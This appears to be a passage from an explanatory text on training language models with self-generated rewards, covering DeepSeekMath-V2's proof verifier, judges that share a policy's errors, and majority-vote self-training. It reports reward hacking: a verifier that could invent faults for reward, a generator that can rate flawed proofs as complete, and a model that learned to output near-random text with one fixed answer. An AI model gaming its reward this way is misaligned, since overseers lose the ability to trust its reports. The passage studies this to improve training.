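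### A proof verifier and a generator trained in turn

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a language model to verify written proofs, which have no final answer to check, and then used it to train a generator that writes them. Experts marked work at two points near the start:

1. An existing model writes proofs for contest problems, and mathematicians score a sample. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
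2. The verifier learns to write a critique and predict the expert's score. Its reward is 1 minus the size of its error.
3. Experts mark a set of the verifier's critiques, because a verifier could earn full reward for the right score while inventing the faults. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict these marks.
4. The verifier trains again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark.
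5. The generator starts from the verifier's parameters and trains on the verifier's scores. Its new proofs then supply material for retraining the verifier.

On held-out proofs, the average mark for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier gave those marks, and the verifier had been trained to get high marks from it.

The generator also has to assess its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaw and nothing if it rates the proof as complete. This rewards honest self-assessment only for flaws that the verifier finds. If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator can earn the full reward by rating the proof as complete.

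Marking new proofs by hand became slower as the errors grew subtler, so the last two rounds used automatic labels. The verifier writes many independent critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the harshest critiques, the proof gets the score those critiques gave it. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

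Repeating the critique helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If a single critique has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 independent critiques will catch it 96% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, all 64 will miss it, and the flawed proof will be used in training as an example of a perfect one.

Mathematicians marked the finished system's best competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. These results are stronger evidence than a win rate from GPT-4, because neither the generator nor the verifier did the marking. However, they came from an extensive search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof.

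The paper also reports that the system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. This is weaker evidence, because the verifier that trained the generator also scored that test. No experiment compares the retrained verifier with the first one, so the results don't show how much the later rounds added.

### An error that the answerer and the judge share

Suppose a model answers two kinds of question and judges its own answers. In arithmetic, 70% of its answers are correct and the rest contain a slip. As a judge, it picks a correct answer over one with a slip nine times in ten. When asked for the capital of Australia, it says Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. As a judge, it picks Sydney over Canberra seven times in ten, because it learned to answer and to judge from the same text.

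In each round, the policy trains on these verdicts with a KL penalty of weight 1. This multiplies the odds of correct arithmetic by 9 and the odds of answering Canberra by 3/7, by the formula from the padding example. The last two columns weight the two kinds of question equally.

| | Correct arithmetic | Canberra | Mean accuracy | Judge's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 70% | 40% | 55% | 1.02 |
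| after round 1 | 95% | 22% | 59% | 1.38 |
| after round 2 | 99% | 11% | 55% | 1.47 |

The judge's score rises in both rounds. Accuracy rises in the first round but falls almost to its starting level in the second, because there are few slips left to remove and the wrong capital keeps becoming more common.

Retraining the judge between rounds doesn't help, for the same reason it doesn't help with raters who like padding. The judge predicts that Sydney will win 70% of comparisons with Canberra, and the new labels match that prediction because the judge supplied them. If the developers kept only the majority verdict from several judgements, every label would favour Sydney, and the judge would become more confident in the wrong answer. Labels taken from an atlas would always favour Canberra, so they would contradict the judge's predictions and retraining could correct them.

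A separate judge would help only if it did not share the policy's mistake. A larger model probably shares fewer of the policy's errors, which may partly explain why PaLM 2-L was much more useful than PaLM 2-XS.

### Agreement between answers

When questions have short final answers, a model can mark its own work by majority vote. It answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. This method uses consistency instead of an outcome, and assumes that right answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do.

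Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 answers per problem. On two of three training sets, it matched the best results of training on true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its answers agreed perfectly, so the reward was close to its maximum.

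*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training pushes a policy towards always giving its most frequent answer to a question, whether that answer is right or wrong. When each question is considered separately, as in the toy example, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

Real networks, however, use the same parameters for every question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers in five models. They estimated that, in large batches, the two updates point in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of training on the other problems outweighed that of the wrong label.

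Their analysis measures how far label errors push an update sideways. Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong label, B the number of problems in a batch, ρ_g the average alignment between the correct updates for different problems, and ρ_e the alignment between the errors. If errors and correct updates are the same size, the sideways push relative to the correct update is

$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}}$$

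In an invented example, 30% of labels are wrong and ρ_g = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), R falls from 0.22 with 256 problems to 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors tend in the same direction (ρ_e = 0.04), R falls only from 0.45 to 0.42 over the same range.

The measurements fit this pattern. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update intact. Reversing the same share by a common rule changed the direction. That rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. A learned reward model, which favours the same kinds of answer on every prompt, also fell short. The self-rewarding loop carries this risk because a bias towards length affects every comparison. Wilson and colleagues warn that their result describes single updates. Over a whole run, training on true answers still performed better.

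The policy's earlier training also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards derived from a model's own outputs worked for Qwen models with strong mathematical training but failed for Llama models. One Llama model succeeded after further training on mathematics and on worked reasoning.

Two precautions seem to delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when it peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses reworded versions of each question. In tests on three Qwen models, accuracy fell sharply with plain majority voting but stayed stable on both the original and reworded questions with the new method. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital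 of Australia will probably give that answer however the question is worded.

### Steps, expert samples and later results

Judging single steps gives a model more chances to notice a mistake. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. A step is often easier to check than a whole solution, and Shao and colleagues similarly found it easier to confirm a reported fault than to find one. But the model is still checking its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked their generator, without special training, to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

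Proofs can be checked without relying on a model's judgement. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a proof that passes is correct. Seed-Prover, which works this way, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. However, the policy has to write in the formal language, and the check doesn't show whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

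Small expert samples, such as the human-checked examples in the self-rewarding loop and the expert marks for DeepSeek's verifier, can correct errors that the model would otherwise repeat, as long as the samples cover those errors.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests how few expert judgements a model needs when it judges its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes and judges plans for research experiments, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 supplies a limited number of written critiques to improve that judging. The researchers measure how much these critiques close the gap between training on Haiku's own scores and training on Opus's. The expert is another model from the same developer, so errors that both models share would go uncorrected.

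Training on later real-world results would avoid this problem. In the shopping experiment, ratings given after the purchase removed the reward for misleading the customer, and a developer could likewise keep a model's verdicts and compare them with what happened. None of the online AI feedback system, the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding loops, or DeepSeek's system trains on such results. The delay is a serious obstacle for them. If advice takes a year to prove right or wrong, a loop that retrains every week would finish about 50 rounds before the first result came in.
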